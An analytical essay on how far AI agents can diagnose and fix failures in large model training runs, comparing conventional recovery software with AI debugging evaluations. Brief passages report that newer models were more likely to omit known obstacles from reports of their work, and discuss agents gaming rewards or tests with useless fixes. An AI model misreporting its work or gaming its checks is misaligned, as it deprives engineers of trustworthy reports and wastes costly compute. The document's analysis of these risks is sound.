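The waiting is a problem for anyone who wants to train an agent on such cases. Suppose a company rewards the agent whenever the crashes stop after its fix. If a fault strikes at random, once every m steps on average, then the chance of seeing no crash in the next n steps, even though the fix did nothing, is:

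chance that a useless fix passes = e^(−n/m)

If a training run crashes every 1,000 steps on average, a useless fix passes a 100-step test 90% of the time. To cut that to 5%, the test has to run for about 3,000 steps, three times the average gap between crashes, which takes 17 hours at 20 seconds per step. A fault that occurs every 10,000 steps needs a test of about a week, whereas a kernel trial takes ten minutes.

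Failures are harder to trace when two faults occur at once. If each fault causes a crash every 1,000 steps, fixing one only halves the crash rate. Over 8,000 steps, the run would crash about 16 times with both faults and about 8 times with one, a difference just large enough to rule out chance in most cases. So the agent would wait almost two days to learn that its fix had worked but another fault remained.

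A run can also recover without the agent finding the cause of the problem. An agent rewarded only for a healthy run would learn to remove every suspect machine and restart, as ByteDance's software does. This is useful, but it isn't diagnosis. False alarms would mislead the agent too. In the excerpts in *GPT-4.5*, a team member estimates that signs that look really bad turn out to be fine about half the time, so an agent that responded to every such sign with a harmless change would appear to have solved about half of them.

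The company could instead grade the agent against its engineers' conclusions, which should work for well-understood incidents. But in the GPT-4.5 case, a grader based on the engineers' vote would have given the right answer the lowest score until someone found the bug. Reliable labels exist mostly for incidents that people could already solve.

### Four separate claims

The late view combines four claims that don't depend on one another. Evidence can support one of them and count against the next.

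| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples: the costly failures are too rare to learn from | Agents diagnose common failures well and new kinds badly, even as they get better at the common ones | An agent that regularly traces kinds of failure it has never met |
| Private records: companies keep their failure logs to themselves | Agents trained on a company's own incidents clearly beat equally capable agents without them | A general model that does as well as one trained on the incidents |
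| Unwritten skill: engineers rely on knowledge that no document contains | Agents with every log and document still do worse than senior engineers | Agents that match senior engineers from the records alone |
| High cost of error: one wrong action can ruin weeks of a flagship run | Companies keep a person approving changes even after agents beat engineers in tests | Companies that let agents change flagship runs without approval soon after such tests |

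Few examples, private records and unwritten skill limit what AI can do, though private records are less of an obstacle for the companies most likely to automate the work, because they own the records. Companies also restrict what they let AI do because errors are expensive. That restriction could keep infrastructure engineering at 4 on Epoch AI's scale even if agents diagnosed every failure correctly.

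The GPT-4.5 bug supports the claim about few examples, because practice on ordinary crashes would not have pointed to the sum function. It is mixed evidence for the claim about private records, since the crash logs were OpenAI's but the faulty code was public. It counts against the claim about unwritten skill, because the engineers' intuition ranked the true cause last, and an agent without that intuition would have been at no disadvantage. That last point deserves some caution, because engineers are more likely to retell cases that surprised them than the many in which an experienced person's first guess was right.

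The people who come closest to holding parts of this view were mostly discussing other topics. On rarity, Hamamoto quotes Tootoonchian as saying that OpenAI, at its scale, sees types of failure that the hardware vendors have never seen. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, answered that work gets stuck wherever models have worse judgement or can't check themselves well enough. This fairly describes diagnosis, although he was speaking about research and engineering in general. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, imagined AI that masters everything people can put into a benchmark or a training environment but still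 falls short in the real world. He thought this unlikely, and said that models already generalise beyond their training to some extent.

In a forum debate about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, one commenter objected mainly that large training runs need people to lay cable, replace parts and secure power. The commenter also argued that training software can't tell which parts of a model a hardware failure has affected, so an AI in charge of the run would be unsure why it was going badly. No one has made a comparable case for the claims about private records and the cost of error. Those claims are inferences from how little companies publish about their failures and how much a flagship run costs.

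### What a system that reads everything could do

Defenders of early automation can reply that these cases are hard for people, who read a few logs at a time, but may be much easier for a system that can read all the logs and code together. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes a good test of this reply, although it comes from OpenAI's data infrastructure rather than a training run. Rockset, a service that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and connected data, had begun to crash in a way that seemed impossible. A function would finish normally, and the program would then jump to an address that held no code. Engineers closely studied a few core dumps, which are snapshots of a program at the moment it crashes. They ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes came from several regions and several types of machine. Every explanation they or ChatGPT could think of had strong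 evidence against it.

The engineers then had ChatGPT write a script that sorted crashes by exactly what had gone wrong, and ran it on every core dump from the previous year. The crashes fell into two unrelated groups. One came from a single region and had a clear start date, and engineers traced it to one physical machine whose processor made errors. The other came from many regions, and they traced it to a race condition that had been in an open-source library for more than 18 years. Rockset's two bugs had looked like one, the reverse of GPT-4.5, where one bug had looked like several. The evidence against the explanation for each Rockset bug had come from the other bug's crashes.

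The old race condition had stayed hidden because it caused crashes only in very unusual circumstances. A program crashed only if an interruption arrived during a window of about a ten-billionth of a second. Rockset interrupted its programs roughly every hundredth of a second, so each pass through the faulty code had about one chance in 100 million of failing. An overloaded machine could make 10,000 passes a second, enough to cause a crash about every three hours. Few other programs combine so many interruptions with so many passes, so a library of other companies' failures would probably not have contained this one.

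The case supports the reply up to a point. Studying a few crashes closely had failed, but a program that examined all of them succeeded. An agent can do that kind of sorting cheaply and without getting bored. But ChatGPT did no better than the engineers while everyone assumed there was a single bug, and it was people who decided to stop studying individual crashes and collect data on all of them. The crashes began a few months before Bronson's June 2026 post, so they are weak evidence about the stronger models released since.

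Better instruments can also supply some of the missing score. Zhou and colleagues' tool, OpGuard, compares a suspect run with a reference run that should compute the same thing. It records a short fingerprint of the numbers at each major operation and finds the first operation where the two runs differ by even one bit. Engineers must first hold constant the random seeds, the order of the data and other harmless sources of variation, so that a mismatch is strong evidence of a real error. At ByteDance, the tool has helped diagnose 20 bugs, 11 of them long-standing, and has cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. Because a program can check for the first mismatch, an agent could use it much as it uses a kernel's running time.

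OpGuard needs a second run for comparison, and replaying part of a large job is expensive. OpGuard can also miss a bug that both runs share, if the bug produces the same wrong answer each time. For example, a reference run for GPT-4.5 might well have called the same buggy sum function.

Reading all the code helps least when the fault is in the hardware. OpenAI stress-tested the bad Rockset machine for several weeks and never reproduced the error, but the engineers didn't need an explanation because the crashes stopped once they took the machine out of service. Swapping machines doesn't fix a software bug like GPT-4.5's, since they all run the same code, but an agent can at least read that code. The late view is most likely to be right about cases where neither remedy is available, because the loss is drifting upwards and engineers can't yet tell what kind of fault is responsible, or whether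 anything is wrong at all.

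## How much conventional software already automates

The early and late views both assume that AI will take work over from engineers. A third view is that conventional software had already taken over routine recovery by 2024, when programs with no language model were restarting most failed runs without human help. If that is right, the important question is how soon AI can do the work that existing software leaves to people, and it matters little when AI learns to handle routine recovery.

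### The recovery loop

*MegaScale* (2024) describes the system that ByteDance used to train on more than 10,000 GPUs. Its recovery loop has six steps:

1. **Heartbeat.** A small program on each machine regularly sends a message to a central program. The message contains the state of the training processes, recent log lines and the amount of network traffic.
2. **Detection.** The central program starts a recovery if a heartbeat doesn't arrive, a process reports an error or the traffic stops.
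3. **Isolation.** The central program pauses the run and has every machine test its internal connections and its links to its neighbours. It then blocks the machines that fail.
4. **Replacement.** The cluster's scheduling software swaps in the same number of machines that have passed the tests.
5. **Reload.** The chips load the latest checkpoint. Many chips need the same part of it, so one chip in each group reads that part from storage and sends it to the others.
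6. **Restart.** Training resumes from that checkpoint.

In one run of several weeks, the system restarted training more than 100 times and handled over 90% of faults by itself. Detecting a fault and running the tests took less than 10 minutes on average, and the run caught up with its earlier progress within another 15 minutes. Engineers dealt with the rest of the faults. For example, if network traffic dropped but didn't stop, the software only alerted them.

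ByteDance's later system, ByteRobust, is faster because it checks the hardware directly. It detects a lost GPU in 10 seconds, while waiting for the training software to time out takes about 10 minutes. Wan and colleagues also keep spare machines switched on with the software already installed. They use past failure rates to estimate how many machines will fail at once, and keep enough spares to cover 99% of cases. A job on 1,024 machines needs only four spares.

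Newer designs avoid stopping the whole job. *PHOENIX* (2026) connects a spare machine to a run still in progress, although its developers have not yet tested it at larger scales. Similar methods exist for reinforcement learning, in which some machines generate answers while others update the model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that lets the machines generating answers continue while those updating the model recover.

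### How often to save

Engineers can calculate the best gap between checkpoints. Suppose a save takes C seconds, failures come every M seconds on average, and the run saves every T seconds. Saving then takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs a share T/(2M). *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the total loss is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives:

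time between saves = √(2 × save time × time between failures)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule. Young proposed it in 1974, and Daly later refined it to include recovery time, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013).

Meta's Llama 3 run had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on average. If a save takes 30 seconds, the rule gives about 14 minutes between saves. Saving and repeated work then each take up 3.7% of the run's time, for a total loss of about 7%, not counting recovery time.

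With the best interval between saves, the fraction of the run lost to saving and redoing work is √(2 × save time ÷ time between failures), so making saves 100 times faster cuts the loss by a factor of 10. If failures came every 18 minutes, as on Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, a run with 30-second saves would lose roughly 24% of its time.

Engineers have therefore worked to make saves faster. In MegaScale, each chip copies its data to its host machine's memory within seconds, then resumes training while a background program moves the copy to storage. ByteRobust sends the data in small pieces when the network is idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for only 0.02 seconds. At Llama 3's failure rate, the rule would then give a save every 21 seconds, about one per training step, and a loss of 0.2% of training time.

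Smaller operators don't always have such software. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports on a Korean cluster of 504 GPUs that ran from August to December 2025. Saving a checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds, loading one took 33 minutes on average, and the cluster lost an average of almost an hour per failure.

### Meta's failure record

The best-known evidence for the third view is Meta's record of training Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that only three interruptions in 54 days needed significant manual work, and that effective training time stayed above 90%.

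Restarting on other hardware would fix most of the 419 unexpected interruptions. About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and silent data corruption only 6.

The count of three probably understates how much people did, because it covers only "significant" manual work on interruptions. Slow machines don't interrupt a run, so the work of finding them isn't counted. Meta's engineers did that work with tools that listed the most suspicious groups of chips, then investigated the top few themselves.

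### Removing machines without finding the cause

ByteRobust tries quick remedies before slower ones. If a check points to a machine, the software removes that machine and restarts the job. Otherwise, it pauses the job and runs tests. If every machine passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job on the same machines. If the job fails again, it undoes the engineers' latest code changes.

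Wan and colleagues counted which remedies worked in 19 jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine that a check had flagged resolved 33% of failures, restarting alone resolved 23%, and undoing code changes resolved 9%. When undoing a change fixes a job, the team that wrote the code still has to find the bug, but training continues while they look, so thousands of GPUs no longer sit idle.

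Hangs are harder because every machine stops and none reports an error. ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each process, which lists the functions it is in the middle of running. Most healthy machines are waiting at the same point, so their traces match. The software finds the machines whose traces differ and looks for a group they all belong to, usually the machines that hold successive layers of one copy of the model. It then removes the whole group. In an example from the paper, one machine had stalled, three others in its group were waiting for it, and the software removed all four.

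In a job on 9,600 GPUs, such a group has eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty, so removing the group also takes six or seven healthy machines out of use. But keeping all 9,600 GPUs waiting for ten minutes wastes 1,600 GPU-hours, as much as leaving seven healthy machines with eight GPUs each idle for 29 hours. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose a hang by hand, which wasted as much GPU time as leaving the seven machines idle for 11 days.

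Other tools find the faulty machine more precisely. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tracks the progress of each piece of data sent between GPUs. At ByteDance, it identifies the GPU responsible within 20 seconds in 60% of cases. Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar tool at Meta by deliberately causing about 1,500 hangs in jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Both papers describe this as finding the root cause, but the tools show where a fault is and not what is wrong with the machine, which is enough for a company that only wants to get its run going again.

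### Elastic recovery at Google

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, its own AI chips, spread over more than one data centre. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour. When chips fail, the software drops the slice of the cluster that contains them and continues with the rest. The switch takes tens of seconds, and the run then proceeds at about 97% of full speed until the slice recovers. Previously, the run had to wait 10 minutes or more for healthy machines. At three interruptions an hour, such waits would have taken up half the time.

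Google also automated much of the search for silent data corruption. When a step produces suspicious numbers, the software immediately repeats it. The calculation is deterministic, so a healthy chip gets the same result both times, and comparing each chip's two results identifies the faulty one. The run repeated about 0.25% of its steps this way, and 6% of the repeats revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700. The rest were false alarms, which each required only a repeated step. Finding a faulty chip used to take Google many hours and now takes a few minutes.

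The run spent 93.4% of its time computing. About half of the remaining 6.6% went on these automatic adjustments, and half on rare cases in which they failed. Some of the computing time also went on debugging the model: 4.5% of the steps that the chips computed were replays or rollbacks for this purpose, which is about 4.2% of the run's total time. Problems that the recovery software couldn't solve therefore took up roughly 7.5% of the run, and those it could solve took up 3.3%.

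Recovery software also has to improve just to keep up with larger runs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that Gemini 1.0 spent 97% of its time on useful training and Gemini 2.5 spent 93%. The later run had better software but used more chips.

### Failures that survive a restart

Replacing machines doesn't fix a software bug, and undoing recent changes works only if the bug is new. Undoing changes resolved 26 of the 300 incidents that Wan and colleagues list for two long training jobs, but it would not have helped with the GPT-4.5 bug, which was in old PyTorch code.

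The Korean cluster's software restarted each failed job after a fixed delay of about 10 minutes, whatever had caused the failure. Only 4 of 12 series of retries got training going again, and three of those succeeded on the first retry. Lablup found that most of the others failed because of software or network problems that a restart could not fix. One job ran well for 25 hours and then failed 30 times in a row. In another case, retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, which left too few usable machines.

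Removing machines can also hide a bug that affects many of them. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug made some storage drives stop accepting data. Salpekar and colleagues report that automation found and removed the affected servers. The run recovered each time, but the bug remained in every server with the same firmware until someone fixed it.

A slow machine raises no error. *MegaScale* reports that about 0.5% of ByteDance's machines were noticeably slower than the rest, some of them by about 10%. Engineers found them by timing sections of the program on every machine and plotting the results on a heat map. ByteRobust now automates part of this by comparing stack traces five times, 10 seconds apart, and removing the group of machines that stands out most often. A run can also slow down for other reasons. In one case, NVIDIA's diagnostic program had undone a clock-speed setting on the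 GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) describes jobs that keep running but perform poorly until an operator adjusts them.

On the Korean cluster, tests with two to four machines did not reveal a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60. Removing machines would not have solved it, since nearly all of them were competing for the same storage. Five organisations had to pool their measurements to find the problem, so an AI agent would have needed access to all five sets of data.

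Restarting after silent data corruption can bring the error back, because the latest checkpoint may already contain the wrong numbers. Frequent saving makes this more likely if the run keeps only its newest checkpoint, since each save overwrites an older and possibly clean one. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) find that when errors take very long to detect, the best interval between checkpoints is at least as long as the detection time, rather than a single step.

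Corruption is also hard to locate. ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic program catches only 70% of the machines that cause it. ByteRobust needed 71 minutes on average to resolve cases where the training numbers became invalid, compared with 93 seconds for common GPU errors. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

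ByteRobust's last resort is to rerun a shortened version of the job on groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The software first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines and finds that the group 12, 13, 14, 15 gives wrong results. It then regroups them by putting every sixth machine together, and finds the fault in the group 1, 7, 13, 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method needs two rounds of tests, but it works only if the fault shows up in both, and some faults appear only once in many hours. Deng and colleagues describe a defective GPU that passed other tests and whose fault reappeared only after more than six hours of trial training.

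### Finding faulty chips by majority vote

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) proposes looking for faulty chips while the run continues. Each chip has a counterpart with the same job in every other replica, and Llama 3's run had 128 replicas. SCOUT periodically gives these matching chips identical inputs and compares their answers. If more than half agree, any chip with a different answer is suspect. Comparing the chips' timing also finds slow ones. If the training software hangs, a separate program on each machine keeps working and compares how far the chips had got.

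These checks can add little computing time. Wang estimates that testing one of 50 layers with three inputs, once every 20 steps, would add about 0.3%. SCOUT also marks a checkpoint as safe only after the checks find no errors, so a restart can load verified numbers.

In tests, SCOUT located all 344 numerical errors that Wang introduced into one kind of model, and it raised no false alarms in 30 runs without faults. But the tests used at most 16 GPUs, and Wang used software to create the faults. Real defects can be intermittent, and SCOUT misses errors that don't recur during a check.

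Like OpGuard, SCOUT can miss a software bug that affects every copy in the same way. As hardware checks improve, software bugs should therefore make up a growing share of the failures that people have to diagnose.

### What is left for AI

The third view weakens part of the case for early automation. Scripts already do most of the work of recovery, including restarting jobs. This work looks easy for AI because it is fast and measurable, but a language model that took over from the scripts would add little and would probably be slower and less predictable.

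AI could still contribute by writing the scripts. ByteRobust is about 40,000 lines of code, which people wrote and have to adapt to new hardware and new ways of dividing up a model. This is ordinary programming with a fairly clear test, since an engineer can break a machine on purpose and see whether the job recovers. It suits current AI much better than working out why a flagship run is going wrong. So AI may take over recovery work early by writing better conventional software, without ever controlling a run.

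The late view is also somewhat weaker because a company can often get past a failure without diagnosing it. If a failure goes away when the software replaces eight machines, it doesn't matter that AI has few examples of it to learn from. But engineers still get the failures that removing machines, restarting the run and undoing code changes have not fixed. These are harder than the average failure, so an AI system that correctly diagnoses 95% of all recorded incidents might still fail on most of the ones that people now handle. Better recovery software makes the remaining cases fewer and stranger, which leaves less for AI to learn from and gives engineers less practice. Language models that read logs and suggest causes would have to do well on these cases.

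The figures for Gemini 2.5 also limit how much computing time AI could save here. If an AI system had prevented every loss from failed recoveries and from debugging the model, it would have saved about 7.5% of the run's time, or about a week in a 90-day run. That is worth a lot of money, but better kernels could save a similar amount. The larger effect would be that companies no longer needed experts on call. Lost time also doesn't capture all the damage, because unnoticed corruption can leave the company with a worse model without delaying the run.

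## How well AI systems now diagnose training failures

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence on whether AI can diagnose the failures that recovery software does not resolve. The company tests new models on bugs that its researchers once tracked down, and it has described how its staff use AI agents for troubleshooting. Tencent and NVIDIA have built conventional software that traces failures across very large clusters.

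### OpenAI's test on real bugs

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. Experienced researchers originally needed hours to days to solve each one. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs and is clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

With only 41 bugs, the test gives an imprecise estimate of Astra's success rate. If the bugs were a random sample of those OpenAI's researchers meet, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 88%.

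OpenAI expects AI to get good at debugging relatively early, because many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. It thinks these tasks may be "an early bellwether for increases in research capability". On the late view, diagnosing failures in large runs will be among the last tasks that AI takes over. Both predictions could come true, because OpenAI's reason applies poorly to a flagship run. A researcher can often confirm why a small experiment failed by rerunning it on a few chips, but confirming a diagnosis on a flagship run can tie up thousands of chips for most of a day.

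Astra's score of 78% is probably higher than the share of the debugging work it could have done, because models probably fail more often on the bugs that took people days. To use invented numbers, if researchers spent 4 hours on each of the 32 bugs Astra solved and 24 hours on each of the 9 it didn't, the solved bugs would account for only 128 of 344 hours, or 37% of the work.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

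How much a model with this success rate helps depends on how long it takes to check its answers. Suppose an agent proposes a diagnosis almost at once and is right with probability p. Engineers working alone need d hours to reach the right diagnosis, and testing any proposed fix takes c hours. Without the agent, the job takes d + c hours. If the engineers test the agent's answer first, and start their own work only when it fails, the job takes c + (1 − p)(d + c) hours on average. Trying the agent first saves time if:

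c < d × p / (1 − p)

The agent gave 32 correct answers in 41, so its odds of being right, p / (1 − p), are about 3.6. Trying it first saves time if people would take longer than the test time divided by 3.6 to find the fault. That threshold is about eight minutes for a research bug with a half-hour test, and about five hours for a fault on a flagship run whose fix takes 17 hours to test. If the agent is right only 30% of the time on such flagship faults, the threshold rises to about 40 hours.

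Engineers would keep working while the test ran, so a wrong answer would delay them less than the formula implies. But the formula shows why an agent that greatly improves debugging in research might help only modestly on a flagship run. The failures there are probably harder to diagnose, which lowers p, and the tests are slower, which raises c.

### What the 41 bugs don't cover

Every case in OpenAI's test is a bug that somebody eventually solved, so the test excludes failures that people never explained and can't measure how often a model would report a bug in a healthy run. False alarms are common, as they were during GPT-4.5's training. An agent that always reports a bug could score well on the test and still send engineers looking for nonexistent bugs every few days.

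Six other tasks in the evaluation come closer to testing whether a model can notice that something is wrong. The model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or badly built training environments that OpenAI found in real experiments, without being told what to look for. But six tasks are too few to measure this skill well, and they concern how a model behaves rather than whether the machines training it are working.

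The bugs also come from research experiments, not from live faults on a flagship run. OpenAI interprets Astra's score as a sign that it has become better at searching large codebases, inspecting experiments and identifying likely causes. Those skills would help more with an old bug in PyTorch than with a chip that gets one multiplication wrong every few hours, because reading the code wouldn't reveal which chip is faulty.

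OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier Astra's debugging score fell short of OpenAI's guideline for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, the level below its highest rating, "Critical". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the new model's system card, reports that OpenAI judged in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High. This rating covers AI research ability as a whole, so it can't be converted into a number of bugs solved, but 78% probably understates what OpenAI's newest public model can do.

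The same commentary quotes a less encouraging result, that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". An engineer who reads that an agent has fixed a crash needs to know if one of the agent's tests still failed. When confirming a fix takes 17 hours of training, the engineer has to rely mostly on the agent's report in the meantime, and an omission can waste those hours.

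### An earlier test with very low scores

OpenAI previously used a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, made up of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. Some had affected large training runs. In that respect the test was closer to the late view's examples than the 41 research bugs are. Models still scored very low on it in 2026. OpenAI then left it out of the tests it introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol, because a review had found some of the problems impossible to solve under the test conditions.

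The flaw makes it hard to tell how strongly the low scores support the late view. A model's success rate on the solvable problems is its score divided by the share of problems that are solvable. If half the problems were impossible, a score of 5% would mean that the model had solved 10% of the rest, which is still poor. If 90% were impossible, the same score would mean that it had solved 50% of the rest. OpenAI says that "some" were impossible, which could describe either case but fits the first better.

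So impossible problems alone probably don't explain the scores. The larger difficulty is that a model may fail such a test either because it reasoned badly or because it lacked evidence that the engineers had. People who get stuck on a fault take another measurement, ask a colleague what changed last week, or try a fix and see what happens. An agent that has to answer from a fixed set of files can't do any of this. Failures would give the late view much support only if the agents had the same evidence and freedom to experiment as the engineers.

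The models that scored so low were also older than Astra. But the two tests contain different problems, and OpenAI chose the earlier set because those problems had held up whole projects. The results therefore don't show a jump from almost nothing to 78% within a few months.

### Finding unknown bugs in trusted code

Security research is particularly relevant to the GPT-4.5 bug because researchers often look for the same kind of memory-access error in code that others have checked many times.

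OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely deployed and hardened against attack. The model received the source code, working builds and standard tools such as debuggers, and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised the tests for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and had a working attack within 12 hours.

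These results count against the claim that AI can't find the cause of a failure without many past examples of it. Nobody had recorded these particular flaws, so the model couldn't have learned about them from old reports, although it had surely seen similar ones. The results also show that a model can keep reading trusted code for a day or more without someone pointing it to the right file, much as the engineer who found GPT-4.5's bug had to do.

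Diagnosing a crash is harder than finding a flaw to attack in two ways. An attacker can use any flaw that works, but an engineer has to find the one that caused a particular crash, and a large codebase may contain fifty memory errors of which only one is responsible. An attacker also knows immediately when an attack has worked, whereas a useless fix for a rare crash can seem to work for hours. An agent could get around both difficulties if it could write a short program that uses the suspected bug to reproduce the crash. That should often be possible for software bugs, but it is much less likely for hardware that fails intermittently.

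### Troubleshooting inside OpenAI

*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's September 2026 account of its own use of AI in daily work, reports that agents have become better at troubleshooting research infrastructure and that engineers receive fewer requests for support. One team stopped holding its regular office hours, where colleagues could bring their problems.

A team is unlikely to cancel its office hours if people still need them, so the cancellation is good evidence that agents are doing real work. But most questions at these sessions are probably common ones, such as why a job won't start or which setting to change. Somebody at the company already knows the answers, and an agent with access to the code and documents can find them. People who hold the late view expect AI to do well on these problems. Their claim is about failures that nobody has seen before, which engineers are unlikely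 to save for office hours.

The account also reports that people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed an even smaller share of all such tasks alone. If 80% of the tasks succeeded, for instance, agents completed fewer than 40% without help. Some interventions may have been trivial, such as granting access to a file, and others may have rescued an agent that was on the wrong track, but either way a person had to be available. That is closer to 3 on Epoch AI's scale, where AI does large pieces of the work under close direction, than to 5.

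Agents can also help with the hardest failures indirectly, by answering routine questions so that infrastructure engineers have more time for the few faults that delay a flagship run. OpenAI could therefore diagnose these faults faster even if agents never solved one.

### Narrowing the search on a large cluster

The tools that already work on live large runs are mostly conventional. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for slowdowns, which the Chinese technology company Tencent has used for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. In one job on 4,096 GPUs, many training steps took more than twice as long as they should have, which wasted 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's compute.

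ByteDance's tools can trace many problems like this to a machine or a network link, but not to the kernel that slowed down. A profiler can identify the kernel, but it slows the run by 5% to 30%. That is too much for engineers to leave one on all the time, and a brief slowdown may be over before they start it. ARGUS records continuously and slows training by less than 2%. On a job that would otherwise lose 7% to slowdowns, a 2% overhead is worthwhile only if engineers can use the records to prevent more than about a quarter of the loss.

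ARGUS records which functions the Python program on each machine is running, how long each phase of a training step takes, and when each kernel starts and how long it runs. These records are much more useful together. If a phase took too long but all its kernels ran at normal speed, the GPU must have been waiting. The Python functions recorded at that moment may show that the program had paused to clear unused memory or was still loading data.

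Each GPU runs between 10,000 and 100,000 kernels a minute, so the full records are far too large to compare across the cluster. ARGUS groups similar kernels and stores statistics about each group, which shrinks the record for one GPU and one step from 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes. For 10,000 GPUs, that still adds up to 27 megabytes per step, about as much as the text of 50 novels. Simple statistical tests can search this data without a language model, which would be slow and expensive to run on all of it at every step. The tests find the period when steps slowed down, then the GPUs and the phase responsible, and then the kernel.

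That leaves engineers with a handful of GPUs and a short period to examine by hand. Zhou and colleagues present ARGUS as a way to narrow this manual analysis, and engineers still have to confirm the cause. A language model might help here, because the evidence is now small enough to read, ARGUS keeps the detailed records, and working out why a particular kernel slowed down on a particular GPU at a particular time requires knowledge of code and hardware that current models have. But Tencent's results are evidence for its statistical tools and engineers, and they don't show how well an AI agent would find the cause.

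### Telling causes from symptoms

An agent that reads the logs of a large run can easily mistake correlation for cause, because when one part fails, almost everything goes wrong at once. In one of Tencent's cases, a slow GPU looked like a network problem. Suppose seven GPUs finish their arithmetic in 10 seconds, an eighth takes 12, and exchanging the results takes 1 second once all eight are ready. The seven healthy GPUs each record 3 seconds in the exchange, including the wait, while the slow one records only 1. An agent that looked for the longest network times would flag the seven healthy GPUs and miss the slow one.

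Crashes are similarly misleading. A single error can produce thousands of messages on other machines, and the error that stops a job may be far from where the trouble began, as NVIDIA (2026) explains in its announcement of a tool called Attribution. The most frequent message is therefore a poor guide to the cause. The earliest is better but not reliable, because some faults do damage for a while before any program reports them.

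Attribution, which NVIDIA had used internally for years before releasing it as open source in November 2026, applies fixed rules to separate the original fault in a job from its consequences. It collects the job's logs, network measurements and record of which machines it used, then picks out significant events, such as GPU error codes and failed transfers. The rules cover the timing of these events and how they interact. In NVIDIA's example, a poor signal on a link between GPUs in one machine caused communication errors across the job. Attribution identifies the link as the root cause, lists the other errors as symptoms and shows the evidence for both.

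Unlike a language model, a fixed rule always gives the same diagnosis for the same evidence and can be read by an engineer who doubts the result. But somebody has to think of a failure before writing a rule for it, and it's hard to imagine anyone doing that for a bug in PyTorch's sum function. The argument about conventional software still applies to diagnosis as well as recovery, since programs without AI can now name the causes of many familiar failures as well as restart the jobs. As with recovery, AI may contribute most by writing the software, for example by turning each newly solved failure into another rule.

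NVIDIA uses Attribution on millions of jobs a week across hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but most of those jobs must be small. If the figures were 3 million jobs and 300,000 GPUs, the average job could use at most 17 GPU-hours, whereas Beam's run used 3.2 million. The number of jobs also doesn't show how accurate Attribution is, since a tool can analyse a million failures and still be wrong about the unusual ones.

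Having many jobs to compare does help reveal patterns that no single job shows. On one large cluster, Attribution compared port errors, broken connections and scheduling records, and found that failures were concentrated at particular ports on machines and network switches. If a port fails once in each of forty jobs run by different teams, each team sees only one failure, which looks like bad luck. Bronson's engineers at OpenAI made progress on Rockset in the same way, by sorting a year of crashes instead of studying a few.

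### How close the evidence comes to a flagship run

The table lists this evidence roughly by how close it comes to a live flagship run, starting with the furthest. All the cases involve real flaws or faults, but they differ in whether the system was live, how large the job was and how much of the diagnosis AI did.

| Evidence | Live system? | Type of job | What finds the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
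| Astra's security tests | No | Browser and operating system | AI agent |
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | No | Research experiments | AI agent |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | No | Major projects, including some large runs | AI model, mostly without success |
| Rockset crashes | Yes | Search service | Engineers, with a script that ChatGPT wrote |
| OpenAI's internal troubleshooting | Yes | Research infrastructure | AI agents, often with human help |
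| NVIDIA Attribution | Yes | Mostly small jobs, some large | Fixed rules |
| ARGUS | Yes | Large runs | Engineers, after software narrows the search |

In the available evidence, AI does less of the diagnosis as the setting gets closer to a flagship run. GPT-6 Astra is a possible exception. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that other models had a significant role in supervising its training, though "supervising" could mean anything from watching for crashes to grading the model's answers.

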